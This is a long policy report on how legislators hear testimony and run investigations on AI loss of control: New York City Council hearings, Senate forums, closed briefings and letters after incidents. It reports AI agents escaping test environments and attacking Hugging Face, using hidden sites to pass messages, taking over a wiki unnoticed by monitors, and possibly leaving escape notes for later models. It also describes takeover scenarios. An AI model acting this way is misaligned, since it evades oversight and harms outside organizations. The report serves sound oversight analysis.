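Kokotajlo said he had seen a culture of racing and breaking things when he worked at OpenAI, and that friends at OpenAI and Anthropic had told him it persisted. He also read out the words of a current OpenAI researcher who barely looks at raw code anymore. The researcher's words support Coxon's account, although the Council could not question the researcher.

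Kokotajlo's main point was that developers are bad at noticing when a model has the wrong goals, and that they might think they had solved the problem after applying "some duct tape that will fall off later". He said that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had reasonable-looking scores on OpenAI's alignment tests, and that the company took days to find out what they had done. He knew this from OpenAI's disclosures, not from his own work there. The incident is good evidence that the tests missed something important. His claims that the problem will get much worse, and that AI will do all the research itself within one to three years, are forecasts. If AI did all the research, people would know only what it reported to them, like a board of directors that relies on its managers.

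Turner gave the most detailed first-hand account, describing his attempt to stop Google from signing a Pentagon contract that, he said, had no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He sent Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two senior policy executives, and Google signed before the executives had finished evaluating them. Emails could confirm or refute his account. The account shows how one company treated an employee's objection to military uses, but it gives the Council little evidence about whether Google can control its models.

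Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three" and called himself relatively optimistic for someone in the field. In his scenario, AI systems use blackmail, hacking, engineered disease or armed drones to seize infrastructure and parts of government, and people try to switch them off too late.

Coxon, Turner and Hubinger estimate the chances of different events, so legislators should not average their numbers. Coxon's figure of more than half is for losing control of AI, Turner's figure of one third is for a takeover, and Hubinger's 10% is for extinction within ten years. All three could be right, because people might lose control of AI and survive.

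### What the companies said under oath

Meta agreed to testify in late September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed only after the Council threatened to subpoena them, according to Speaker Julie Menin in Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026). Anthropic sent Logan Graham, who heads the team that tests its models for dangerous abilities. The other three sent policy staff: Morgan Dwyer for OpenAI, Alice Friend for Google and Shane Cahill for Meta.

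Menin asked each of them to "quantify the risk posed by AI in the worst case catastrophic scenario". Dwyer said that she did not know, and that it did not matter whether the chance was 1%, 10% or 20%, because "none of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that developers should not train a model unless they can make an extremely strong case that they can keep it under human control. KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026) reported that Menin called this "flippant at best". After hearing from all four, Menin concluded that none of the companies could quantify the risk.

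The question was hard to answer well because it named no event or time period and mixed how bad a disaster would be with how likely it is. "I don't know" was probably an honest answer. But some of the companies' own researchers give numbers, as Hubinger had a month earlier, so Menin could have asked Graham whether he agreed with his colleague.

Dwyer's last sentence was more useful than a percentage because it set a standard that OpenAI can fail to meet. The obvious next question was whether OpenAI had made such a case in writing for the models that attacked Hugging Face. Menin came closer to asking this when she demanded a commitment under oath to withhold any model that fails internal or external safety tests, according to EFE's *Nueva York considera "inaceptables" las explicaciones de SpaceX*. The Council can later check whether such a commitment was kept.

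The companies were more forthcoming about policy. Dugan, who covered the hearing for The Wall Street Journal, reported that the witnesses from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta supported outside evaluators. Friend wanted a comprehensive federal framework and repeated Google's view that whatever is illegal without AI is still illegal with it. That principle covers misuse reasonably well, but if a model acts against everyone's intentions, prosecutors may find nobody who meant to break the law.

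Menin also asked about a report that OpenAI had fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. Dwyer said that she had not taken part in the decision and did not know the reason, but that OpenAI had strong policies against retaliation. All of this may be true. A company would rather choose its own witness because a policy executive can honestly not know what a manager did, so a council that wants the answer has to summon the manager.

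### SpaceXAI's absence and return

Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sent no one on 5 October, although the Council had subpoenaed it the week before. The company wrote in a letter that it wanted to work with the city but would not attend, according to CBS News' *New York City Council holds landmark AI oversight hearing*. Menin threatened to ask a state court to enforce the subpoena, and the company agreed to appear on 16 October.

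SpaceXAI's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, testified by video in response to a subpoena. The New York City Council also heard from Devin Kim, a former employee who says that SpaceXAI fired him after he raised safety concerns about Grok. BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI* reported Kim's statement that only three of about 200 technical employees had worked on safety training during his time there. Castillo Madrid said that she knew nothing of his dismissal or his allegations. Kim's figure is still useful because payroll records would settle whether it is correct, regardless of his motives.

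### The bills before the Council

The New York City Council was considering ten bills. Shore News Network's *New York City Council Says AI Existential Threat* describes the main proposals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, responded to the proposals in written testimony by Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*.

| Proposal | The Chamber's position |
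|---|---|
| Outside validation and a human-operated shutdown before anyone may sell or use certain models in the city; fines of up to $25,000 per violation (Introduction 2602) | Limit it to high-risk uses and require risk assessments, not approval |
| A right to sue companies without reasonable safeguards when foreseeable misuse of their AI causes harm (2600) | Opposed |
| A 25% share of the money recovered for the person whose complaint led to it (2605) | Opposed |
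| Disclosure of AI safety incidents, within 24 hours for city agencies (2601) | Allow more time to verify facts |
| Protection for employees and some contractors who report AI dangers | Supported for good-faith reports |
| A ban on unauthorized AI depictions of elected officials (504) | Restrict it to actual harms |

The shutdown requirement addresses the fear of losing control most directly. Coxon told the Council that kill switches might help in the short term but would not be enough later, according to Al Bayan's *باحث سابق في «أوبن إيه آي» و«أنثروبيك»*. He wanted developers to slow down before they build systems that can defeat such a switch. The city also cannot control which models a developer trains in another state, only which ones businesses use in New York.

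### Public-interest groups before Congress

The AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, campaigns against commercial surveillance, the concentration of power in a few firms and a lack of public accountability, as Brennan (2024) told the Council in *Rejecting Corporate Capture of New York City’s Public AI Infrastructure Projects*. On 11 June 2026 the institute's co-director, Sarah Myers West, testified to the Senate Banking Committee at a hearing on AI and the American dream. She warned that the industry poses risks to the economy and the public whether or not there is an AI bubble, according to the AI Now Institute (2026). A senator could accept her whole argument without deciding whether developers will lose control of their models.

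The Center for AI and Digital Policy compares national AI policies and presses for laws based on human rights. In March 2023, two months before Altman first appeared in the Senate, its president, Merve Hickok, told a House Oversight subcommittee that the United States lacked the safeguards, laws and government expertise it needed for AI. The group also got its long report into the printed record of Altman's hearing, though that doesn't mean members read it.

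Other groups campaign on the risk of human extinction from AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked that risk with pandemics and nuclear war, and both Altman and Amodei signed it. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network raised a similar concern when he testified to the House in June 2025. These groups depend heavily on the experiments that developers publish, so their testimony does not give Congress an independent check on the developers' findings.

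### Loss of control or present harms

Some public-interest groups think that talk of catastrophe distracts lawmakers from people AI is already hurting. *Testimony* (2026), a written submission to the New York State Senate hearing, criticizes recent state legislation for covering only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and only disasters that kill more than 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. It recommends broader rules for AI systems of every size.

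The best argument for putting present harms first is that legislators can verify them. Jess Asato, a British member of Parliament, told the Council about explicit images that Grok had allegedly made of her without her consent. Menin then showed that Grok would produce a sexualized image of Menin herself within seconds. Nobody can demonstrate a catastrophic loss of control in a hearing room. If lawmakers spend the little time they have for AI debating something that may never happen, people like Asato will wait longer for help.

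Those who put loss of control first reply that the worst case may be irreversible. A court can restore a benefit that a faulty program denied, and a legislature can tighten a weak privacy law after a scandal. If an AI system permanently escapes human control, lawmakers may not get a second chance, so a rule that Congress must wait for victims would be useless against this danger. They add that training auditors and agreeing on tests takes years, so lawmakers must start while the evidence is still thin.

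The two causes compete for hearing time. At the 16 October hearing on SpaceXAI's safety, Menin ended by attacking the company's record on sexualized images. The causes compete less in the text of a bill. Introduction 2602 would have validators examine privacy and unequal treatment as well as safety, and it would also require an off switch.

A bill that addresses both present harms and loss of control has to cover many more companies than one about loss of control alone. The Chamber objected that the Council's definitions could cover ordinary customer-service software, which has nothing to do with losing control of a frontier model. Separate bills would avoid that objection. The argument about distraction therefore supports giving present harms their own hearings, but it is a poor reason to leave the largest developers without rules.

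### The legal protection of whistleblowers

Federal whistleblower laws cover particular subjects, such as securities fraud and workplace safety, so a researcher who thinks a legal experiment is dangerous may have no federal protection if the company fires her for reporting it. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to close this gap. The bill would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law involving AI, a security lapse that could let someone steal the technology, or a failure to deal with a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later go to court, and could win reinstatement and double back pay. Companies could not use a contract to make employees give up these rights.

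The bill would cover reports to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress. It would not clearly cover a thread on X, which is how Coxon gave the warning. The word "specific" might also exclude a general belief that the whole industry will lose control of AI, though it fits Kim's claim about the size of a safety team.

Since January 2026, California law has protected employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their jobs involve assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Coxon worked on pretraining, so the law might not have covered him. The New York City proposal would cover a wider group of employees and some contractors.

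Before the hearing, Menin said whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard" and invited current and former employees to come forward publicly or in confidence (Chen, 2026, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*). The 25% reward might persuade someone to risk a well-paid career, but it would also give a future witness a financial interest in the accusation. The Chamber opposes the reward partly because it expects that interest to lead to speculative lawsuits.

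### Motive

Every witness has some reason to mislead, and financial motives are the easiest to examine. Solender reported that Coxon gave up his equity in Anthropic when he left. That makes a financial motive unlikely, but he had worked there for only four months, and a member could ask how much the shares were worth and whether he still owns any in OpenAI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company and expected to lose his equity as a result. OpenAI later said that it would not take back former employees' vested shares. The company witnesses were defending their employers' business, and members could have asked them the same questions about stock.

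Advocacy groups need donors, and a frightening forecast can help them raise money. The Chamber relies on member companies that would bear the cost of the rules it opposes. House rules require nongovernmental witnesses to disclose federal grants and foreign government payments related to a hearing's subject, but not private donations or shareholdings, so members have to ask about those. Reporters also have interests, and Dugan's article discloses that the Journal's owner has commercial agreements with OpenAI and Google.

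Grievance and ideology are harder to measure. Turner told the Council that he "felt ashamed" of Hassabis and of working at Google, and he opposed the Pentagon contract on principle. Kim says that his employer fired him unjustly. Both have a reason to make a former employer look bad. AI Now distrusts concentrated corporate power, and the Chamber distrusts new regulation, whatever the bill. Groups with settled views tend to notice evidence that fits them, even if all their members are sincere.

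Rivalry between companies also makes testimony harder to assess, because a warning about one developer can help its competitors, just as Altman's licensing plan could have helped OpenAI. Coxon criticized both of his employers, which makes it less likely that he was acting for either, although he was kinder to Anthropic. Some skeptics suspect that talk of extinction is marketing, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. But Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for controlling such a product would be poor marketing.

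A witness's bad motive matters less when the claim can be checked. If SpaceXAI's records show three safety trainers among 200 technical staff, Kim is right even if he wants revenge. Coxon's forecast can't be checked against records like these, and the equity he gave up is evidence only that he believes the forecast.

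## Closed briefings and demonstrations

Congress gets much of its information about frontier models in private sessions. These usually produce no transcript, so the public learns about them from leaks, from what participants tell reporters, and from any documents the host publishes. The Senate's AI Insight Forums of 2023 were the largest series and produced an unusually large written record. The sessions of 2026 were smaller and more secretive, and several were about models the public could not yet use.

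### The Insight Forums of 2023

In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, promised a series of private discussions between senators and invited guests, because he thought the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI. He hosted these forums with the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) pieces together what happened from official statements and interviews with guests, and is the source of most of the figures below. The estimate of ten senators comes from a guest who spoke to the Washington Examiner (*Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries*).

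| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | Senators besides the hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening session | 22 | More than 60 |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | At least 3 |
| 1 November | Jobs | 15 | Unknown; mostly staff |
| 1 November | High-risk uses, such as in finance and health | 16 | About 10 |
| 8 November | Elections | 18 | 11 across both sessions that day |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | (as above) |
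| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | 5 |
| 6 December | Catastrophic risks | 17 | 2 |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | 5 |

The opening session drew about two thirds of the Senate, even though senators could not ask questions. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she had expected "a nothingburger" and had learned a lot. Attendance then fell. Only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla joined the hosts for the session on catastrophic risks, although Miller said the room was more crowded with guests and staff than usual. Aides may have passed on what they heard, but people outside their offices cannot know whether they did.

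### The forum on doomsday scenarios

Loss of control was a main subject at only one of the nine forums, the eighth, which Schumer's office called "Risk, Alignment, & Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". The forum spent one hour on risks and one on solutions. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) raised the risk of misuse, asking whether AI could help someone create a deadly new pathogen. He also asked how many breakthroughs stood between existing models and superintelligence, and worried about how AI systems would interact as people supervised them less.

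He then gave each of the 17 guests up to 30 seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", slang for the probability that artificial general intelligence ends in disaster or turns out well. Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the safety of smarter-than-human AI, gave a double-digit figure. He told Miller that a precise number was not very useful, because every figure he found plausible was unacceptably high. Stuart Russell rejected the question, arguing that people would decide the outcome, not just forecast it. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology think tank, gave no number but put the risk in the same range as other unproven dangers, such as physicists creating a black hole with a particle accelerator.

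Several guests answered zero. Russell told Miller that these guests "coincided almost perfectly" with those who had a financial interest in the matter. A transcript would have let readers check this serious accusation by matching each answer to the guest's employer. Russell also complained that many guests denied the risk while nobody claimed to know how to control such a system. This is a good objection to someone who expects AGI soon and is unworried, but a weaker one to someone who thinks AGI is decades away and that researchers have time to find a solution. Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence* reported that some guests held roughly the latter view.

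The hosts asked guests for written statements of up to five pages, and the public can read most of them. *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, a page from Schumer's office, lists 15 of the 17 guests. It leaves out Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labor group, and Huey-Meei Chang, who studies Chinese technology at Georgetown University. The office also published *Statements From The Ninth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, which lists all 21 guests at the session on national security, and a similar page for the session on innovation, *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. Miller's outlet, Tech Policy Press, gathered the statements from the whole series, according to *AI Insight Forum Testimonies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

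The guests disagreed widely in their written statements. Bourgon (2023), in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum*, argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, began with the speed of progress, noting that the most advanced model of 2019 could not reliably count to ten. Ng (2023), in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". Omaar (2023), in *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum*, thought it misleading to claim that AI developers are playing God.

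However, the guests wrote these statements before the forum. Bourgon dated his 29 November, a week earlier. The statements therefore can't show who answered whom, which questions the senators asked, or whether anyone conceded a point.

The closest thing to an official outcome is the host's summary. In *Senator Schumer Closing Statement*, Schumer (2023) listed four points on which he thought everyone could agree. The last was that alignment research is key to reducing the existential risk from AI, and that the federal government should help it happen quickly. He probably overstated the agreement, since Ng had just told the senators in writing that such fears were overhyped. Without a transcript, a reader can't tell whether the skeptics accepted this point or just didn't object.

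### Developers' briefings in March and April 2026

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had testified about the blackmail experiment in June 2025, met privately with members of the House Homeland Security Committee from both parties in March 2026. They discussed cybersecurity, AI governance, how rivals can copy advanced AI systems and how companies share sensitive technology across borders, according to an Axios report relayed by Newsmax (Thomas, 2026). Anthropic was then suing over the Pentagon's decision to label it a "supply chain risk", but the dispute came up only briefly.

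Loss of control is not among the reported subjects, although questions about it could have come under "governance". Clark had told another House committee nine months earlier that one of his teams would need about a month to check a single model for hidden behavior. If nobody raised the subject, the members missed a good opportunity to ask him whether that had improved.

In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the same committee's staff in separate classified sessions, so neither company could dispute what its competitor told the staff. Anews, a Turkish outlet that also relayed Axios, reported that the companies explained what their newest models meant for cybersecurity. Anthropic was withholding Mythos from the public, and OpenAI was releasing GPT-5.4-Cyber in tiers. A committee aide said the sessions also touched on a White House memo accusing China of copying American models on an industrial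 scale. The topics reported from these sessions were risks of misuse and theft.

In the same week, committee members watched a demonstration of jailbroken models, which are models that someone has altered to get around their safeguards. It showed how such a model could help a person carry out a school shooting or a bombing. August Pfluger, a Texas Republican, said afterwards that what he saw after "a short amount of time typing in questions" was very scary. This demonstration too was about misuse, since the model was helping its user.

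### The Mythos demonstration

Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the committee, saw Anthropic demonstrate Mythos behind closed doors in June 2026. The News International's *'It's scary'* (2026), relaying his interview with Punchbowl News, reports that Anthropic told the model to find a flaw in a banking system and withdraw money from accounts. Mythos did so, then found the same flaw again and fixed it. "They showed us what it could do, and it's scary," Garbarino said.

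This works better than testimony because members can understand that a machine has just emptied a bank account without knowing what a zero-day is (a flaw the software's maker has not yet discovered). They also don't have to decide which expert to trust, because they have seen the result themselves. The repair at the end makes the model look useful as well as dangerous, which suits a company that wants the government to take its product seriously without banning it.

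But a member has seen only one run of one task, and the developer chose both. If a model succeeds once in 20 attempts, the developer can show that one. Engineers may have given the model hints or access that a criminal would not have. The target may also have been a practice system with a planted flaw, which is much easier to rob than a real bank. Garbarino could have asked about all of this, and he would have learned more about the danger from the answers than from the demonstration.

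He also needed a comparison with other models. That month more than 100 cybersecurity experts and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, wrote to the Trump administration about its restrictions on Anthropic's models. AP's *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* reported that they called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many of the signatories regularly used other models for security work, so they had an interest in keeping such tools available but also knew how the tools compared. If they were right, keeping Mythos away from criminals would do little to protect banks.

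The demonstration had a more basic limitation as evidence about loss of control, which is that Mythos took the money because Anthropic told it to. A member who watches a model rob a bank on instruction doesn't learn whether it would do so without one, or whether it would stop when told. Skill at breaking into computers still matters for loss of control, because a model can use it to get out of a test environment, as OpenAI's agents did a few weeks later.

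A committee could ask for a demonstration that addresses these questions. A member or a government tester could choose the task on the day, order the model to stop halfway through, and then inspect the logs of earlier runs, including failed ones. Speaker Menin of the New York City Council did something similar in October when she typed her own request into Grok, so SpaceXAI could not have rehearsed the answer. Even a test like this would be weak evidence if models can recognize when someone is testing them, as Marius Hobbhahn warned the Senate in September.

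After the demonstration, in which a model robbed a bank, Garbarino wanted Congress to act but admitted that he did not know how. He also thought that 95% of his colleagues did not understand what was going on. He praised President Trump's executive order on AI-driven cyber threats and backed a proposed federal framework from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, though the demonstration alone does not justify either choice.

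### How a claim about Mythos changed

On 11 June 2026 Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told a public Senate Banking Committee hearing that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours, not weeks. He attributed this account to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the National Security Agency and U.S. Cyber Command. On 23 June an unnamed official told AP that the model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

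A model that finds a vulnerability in a system's software can't necessarily break into the system. In an invented example, testers give a model the software from ten classified systems, and it finds a serious flaw in nine of them. An official could fairly tell a senator that the model had found weaknesses in almost all of the systems, and the senator might then remember that it "got into" them. But an attacker who knows about a flaw still has to reach the system, which may have no connection to the internet. The attack also has to work on that particular installation and get past any other defenses. The test wouldn't show whether the model could enter only two of the nine systems or all of them.

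Warner may have repeated exactly what Rudd told him, and the anonymous official may have been understating the result. If Mythos only found flaws, the urgent job is to fix them, but if it broke in, senators should also ask whether anyone defending those systems noticed.

Warner's wording could also mislead a listener into picturing a model that attacked the government by itself, because his sentence mentions no actor except "this tool". AP described the episode as testing and mentioned recent cooperation between Anthropic and federal agencies to look for vulnerabilities. On that account, people told the model to look for weaknesses and it did. The test is evidence that Mythos is good at hacking, but it provides little evidence about whether anyone could lose control of it.

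The public can't check either version while the results remain classified, but senators can ask Rudd in a classified session how many systems the model tested, how many it entered and what access it started with. They could also ask him to approve one unclassified sentence for members to use in public, which would have prevented most of this confusion.

### Altman's meetings in July

On 27 July 2026, six days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Warner's office announced that he would meet Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that week. His spokesperson did not say what they would discuss, according to Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman, Nvidia's Huang to meet*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman and Jensen Huang to meet Senate Intelligence’s top Democrat*, inferred a link between the invitation and the attack.

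Two days later Altman met Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, as both senators' offices confirmed. Reuters' *OpenAI's Sam Altman discusses rogue agent and new AI models* still described the Warner meeting as expected, so it does not confirm that the meeting took place. Altman said he had talked about the hack "a little bit" with senators, but it was not the focus of that day's meetings. He had come to talk about OpenAI's upcoming models. Loss of control therefore seems to have been a side issue, although OpenAI had just disclosed an incident that at least resembled it.

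The most useful known answer of the visit was Altman's reply to a reporter who asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems. He said, "I mean there could be, yeah," according to The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*. When someone asked whether the company was looking into those systems, he said "Thank you" and moved on. In September, six research groups reported that the agents had used at least ten other undisclosed sites to pass messages. If a senator asked Altman the same question in private, nobody outside the room can compare his answer with the researchers' findings.

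### The Sanders briefing

On 16 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing, mainly about loss of control. *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm* (Curi, 2026) reported that his invitation mentioned Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". The session was due to last an hour. The three speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI; Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

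The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* contrasted this list with the 2023 forums, which it said included technology executives, and described the three speakers as having no direct stake in how Congress writes the rules. No one has reported that they have a financial stake, but Tegmark's institute lobbies for particular rules, and Sanders had already introduced a bill to pause AI development. The eighth forum had a wider range of opinion than the briefing because it included Ng and Omaar as well as Bengio and Bourgon. Tegmark (2023) had also already given the Senate five policy recommendations three years earlier, in *Written Statement of Dr. Max Tegmark to the AI Insight Forum*.

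Cotra probably had the most to add, because she had examined an actual incident. In another, according to The Next Web, OpenAI's models took over a German wiki for two months. No monitoring system caught it, and two outside researchers found it by searching the internet. A senator who heard about this could reasonably conclude that developers don't always know what their agents are doing, which is a more specific lesson than a forecast of superintelligence and one that a law on monitoring could address.

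Sanders invited senators from both parties, but John Kennedy of Louisiana was the only Republican who came, according to HuffPost Greece (2026), which drew on a report by NBC News. Kennedy said afterwards that the danger was that AI would improve itself and become an independent species instead of a tool under human control. This is close to the definition of loss of control, and closer than anything he asked Altman in May 2023. He may have learned it from Hinton that afternoon or already believed it for months.

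Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that AI agents were beginning to replicate themselves and that time was running out to gain real control over them. The studies that Uuk and colleagues reviewed don't support a claim that strong, but they covered older models, and Cotra may have described something newer. If Warren had heard this at a public hearing, readers could look up who told her and what they based it on.

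Reports disagree even about where Hinton made the most quoted remark of the day, that Congress had "Maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act. NDTV Profit (2026), citing the same NBC report, placed it inside the briefing, while HuffPost Greece placed it in his remarks to reporters afterwards. HuffPost Greece also wrongly reported that Hinton himself asked the Senate to pass a bill that evening, which only a senator can do. These details matter little, but the public also has to rely on secondhand reports for the important parts of the briefing.

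### Schumer's request for a classified briefing

Two days before Sanders's session, Schumer asked the Trump administration to give all senators a classified briefing on AI. *Schumer seeks classified Senate briefing on AI risks and China* (2026), a staff report by the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, listed three subjects for the briefing: how the government tests frontier models before release, how it keeps advanced chips and equipment from China, and how it would defend hospitals, power grids and other infrastructure against AI-enabled attacks. Senators had held their first classified session devoted entirely to AI in the summer of 2023, according to the Senate AI Working Group's *Roadmap for AI policy in the United States Senate*.

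Only the first subject could cover loss of control, and only if the government tests for it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that Schumer wanted to know how officials assess potentially severe risks under a voluntary framework that the White House had completed in August but not published. His announcement gave neither a date for the briefing nor the names of the officials who would attend. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) described the Democrats as still pushing for answers, which suggests they had not got what they wanted.

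### The dispute over secrecy

Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy had opposed the Insight Forums before the first one met. On 30 November 2026, as Senate Democrats prepared to choose their next leader, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) argued in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI* that the party should not repeat the forums. They objected that technology executives got extraordinary access to senators while the press and the public could not hear or test the executives' claims. They pointed out that the 9/11 Commission held public hearings even though it dealt with terrorism. They called for a series of public hearings on AI early in 2027, with workers, parents, independent scientists and people harmed by AI among the witnesses.

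The objection about access applies to some sessions more than others. Miller estimated that about 60% of the guests at the opening forum were well-known figures from large technology companies. At the ninth, two civil liberties groups and one union sat among many defense and technology firms. Across the first six forums, though, 44 of the 108 guests came from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The developers' briefings of 2026 were more one-sided than the forums, because the companies met staff and members without other outside groups present.

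Hickok and Rotenberg also think secrecy helped defeat legislation. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI and privacy failed despite support from both parties, and they argue that without public hearings neither the press nor the public understood the proposals or why they were needed. This is the weakest part of their case, because Congress did hold public hearings. Blumenthal's subcommittee held hearings on AI in May, July and September 2023, and two other Senate committees held them in the week of the first forum. Congress held many more over the next three years but still had no law on loss of control by December 2026. Schumer blamed Republicans for walking away from the negotiations.

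Schumer's main argument for closed doors, which he made in 2023, was that guests spoke frankly. After the first forum he said that they "talked to each other unvarnished" (*Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*), and *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* calls the discussions candid and direct. Some guests agreed that they could speak more freely than at a hearing. One result was that the head of Clearview AI, a controversial facial recognition company, got a lot of the time at the fourth forum, while another guest complained that she never got to raise her hand a second time.

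The argument that closed briefings encourage candor would be much stronger if people had admitted things in private that they denied in public. Miller's account of the eighth forum contains no such admission, and Bourgon, Ng and Russell apparently took the same positions there as they did in public. Secrecy may be more useful to lawmakers, who can ask basic questions without looking foolish on television. If Garbarino is right about how little his colleagues understand, that is a real benefit, but the answers could still be made public later.

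Secrecy is easier to defend when the information is dangerous or confidential. A public hearing on unrepaired flaws in the banking system would help thieves. Developers might also refuse to discuss an unreleased model if competitors could listen, and Congress needs to hear about such models before they reach the public. These reasons apply to the classified sessions of April 2026 and perhaps to Altman's meetings, but hardly to the Insight Forums, where the guests' views were not secret and Schumer's office put most of their statements online.

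The 2026 sessions have attracted less criticism than the forums, but they left less for outsiders to check. The public has the forums' guest lists, subjects and most of the written statements, but only a few sentences from the briefings by Clark, OpenAI and Anthropic, which Axios obtained from participants and aides. In 2023, Warren called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent". She attended Sanders's closed session three years later, which was consistent with her objection to executives, but that session also lacked a public record.

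In November 2026 Schumer's spokeswoman said he was developing an AI agenda with the incoming committee heads, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. That would return much of the work to committees that usually meet in public, though it falls short of the commitment to open hearings that Hickok and Rotenberg want. A committee can also hold both closed and open sessions. The Associated Press reported that in early December lawmakers questioned Huang once in private and once in public about whether advanced chips could have reached China. Members can then use the public session to get a witness to repeat on the record anything from the private session that was not secret.

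For the parts that must remain secret, a committee can invite a second expert who is allowed to hear the evidence and has no ties to the developer. It can also keep a sealed transcript, as investigators do when they take sworn testimony in private.

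## Investigations after AI incidents

Most testimony legislators hear about loss of control concerns events that have not happened. After an incident, they can ask who knew about it and when, demand the emails and logs from that week, and compare a witness's answers with records that employees wrote before they expected a committee to read them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested broke out onto the internet and into Hugging Face's systems, and members of Congress have pursued the incident. The Australian parliament has pursued one from a month earlier, in which another OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, the country's national health insurance system.

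### From letter to public session

A congressional investigation usually starts with a letter that sets out questions and a deadline. The letter, or an annex to it, may also request documents such as emails. Staff try to read the documents before they interview anyone so that they know which answers to doubt. Interviews are usually private, and it helps to interview witnesses separately so that they can't adjust their accounts to match. If the company withholds documents or a witness doesn't appear, the committee can issue a subpoena. A public session is most useful at the end, when members already know most of the answers and want the witness to give them on the record.

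Committees often take these steps in a different order. In 2025 Josh Hawley's Senate subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots that harm children before it demanded documents from Meta. Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta*, told the company that the hearing had clarified what evidence Congress needed, and gave it until 17 October to supply everything listed in a detailed annex.

### The House letters

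Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wanted Sam Altman to answer questions under oath within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to Common Dreams' *Casar Demands Hearing After OpenAI Model Goes 'Full Cybercriminal' on Another Firm*. Dozens of public-interest groups and academics also asked Congress to investigate. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* noted that a Republican Congress might not act on a request from liberal organizations.

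House Democrats sent three letters on 10 August. In the first, 19 members asked Speaker Mike Johnson to schedule open hearings with Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei (MeriTalk, *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs*). Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that the decision belonged to Johnson and the Republican committee chairs, and saw no sign that Johnson had changed his mind.

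In the second letter, 29 signatories asked OpenAI to release its logs and answer 23 questions by 24 August. The third letter went to Anthropic, which had disclosed on 30 July that its own models had got into the systems of three organizations during tests.

The questions to OpenAI, which the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) published, were better than most of those members had asked about loss of control at hearings. The signatories asked when OpenAI could have halted the attack and what that would have required. They also asked how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorized limits, and whether any model had left notes to help later models escape, as Reuters had reported. Finally, they asked what OpenAI still did not know. Staff had time to draft the questions without the five-minute limit that applies at hearings, and they were asking about a real event.

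### What the reports added

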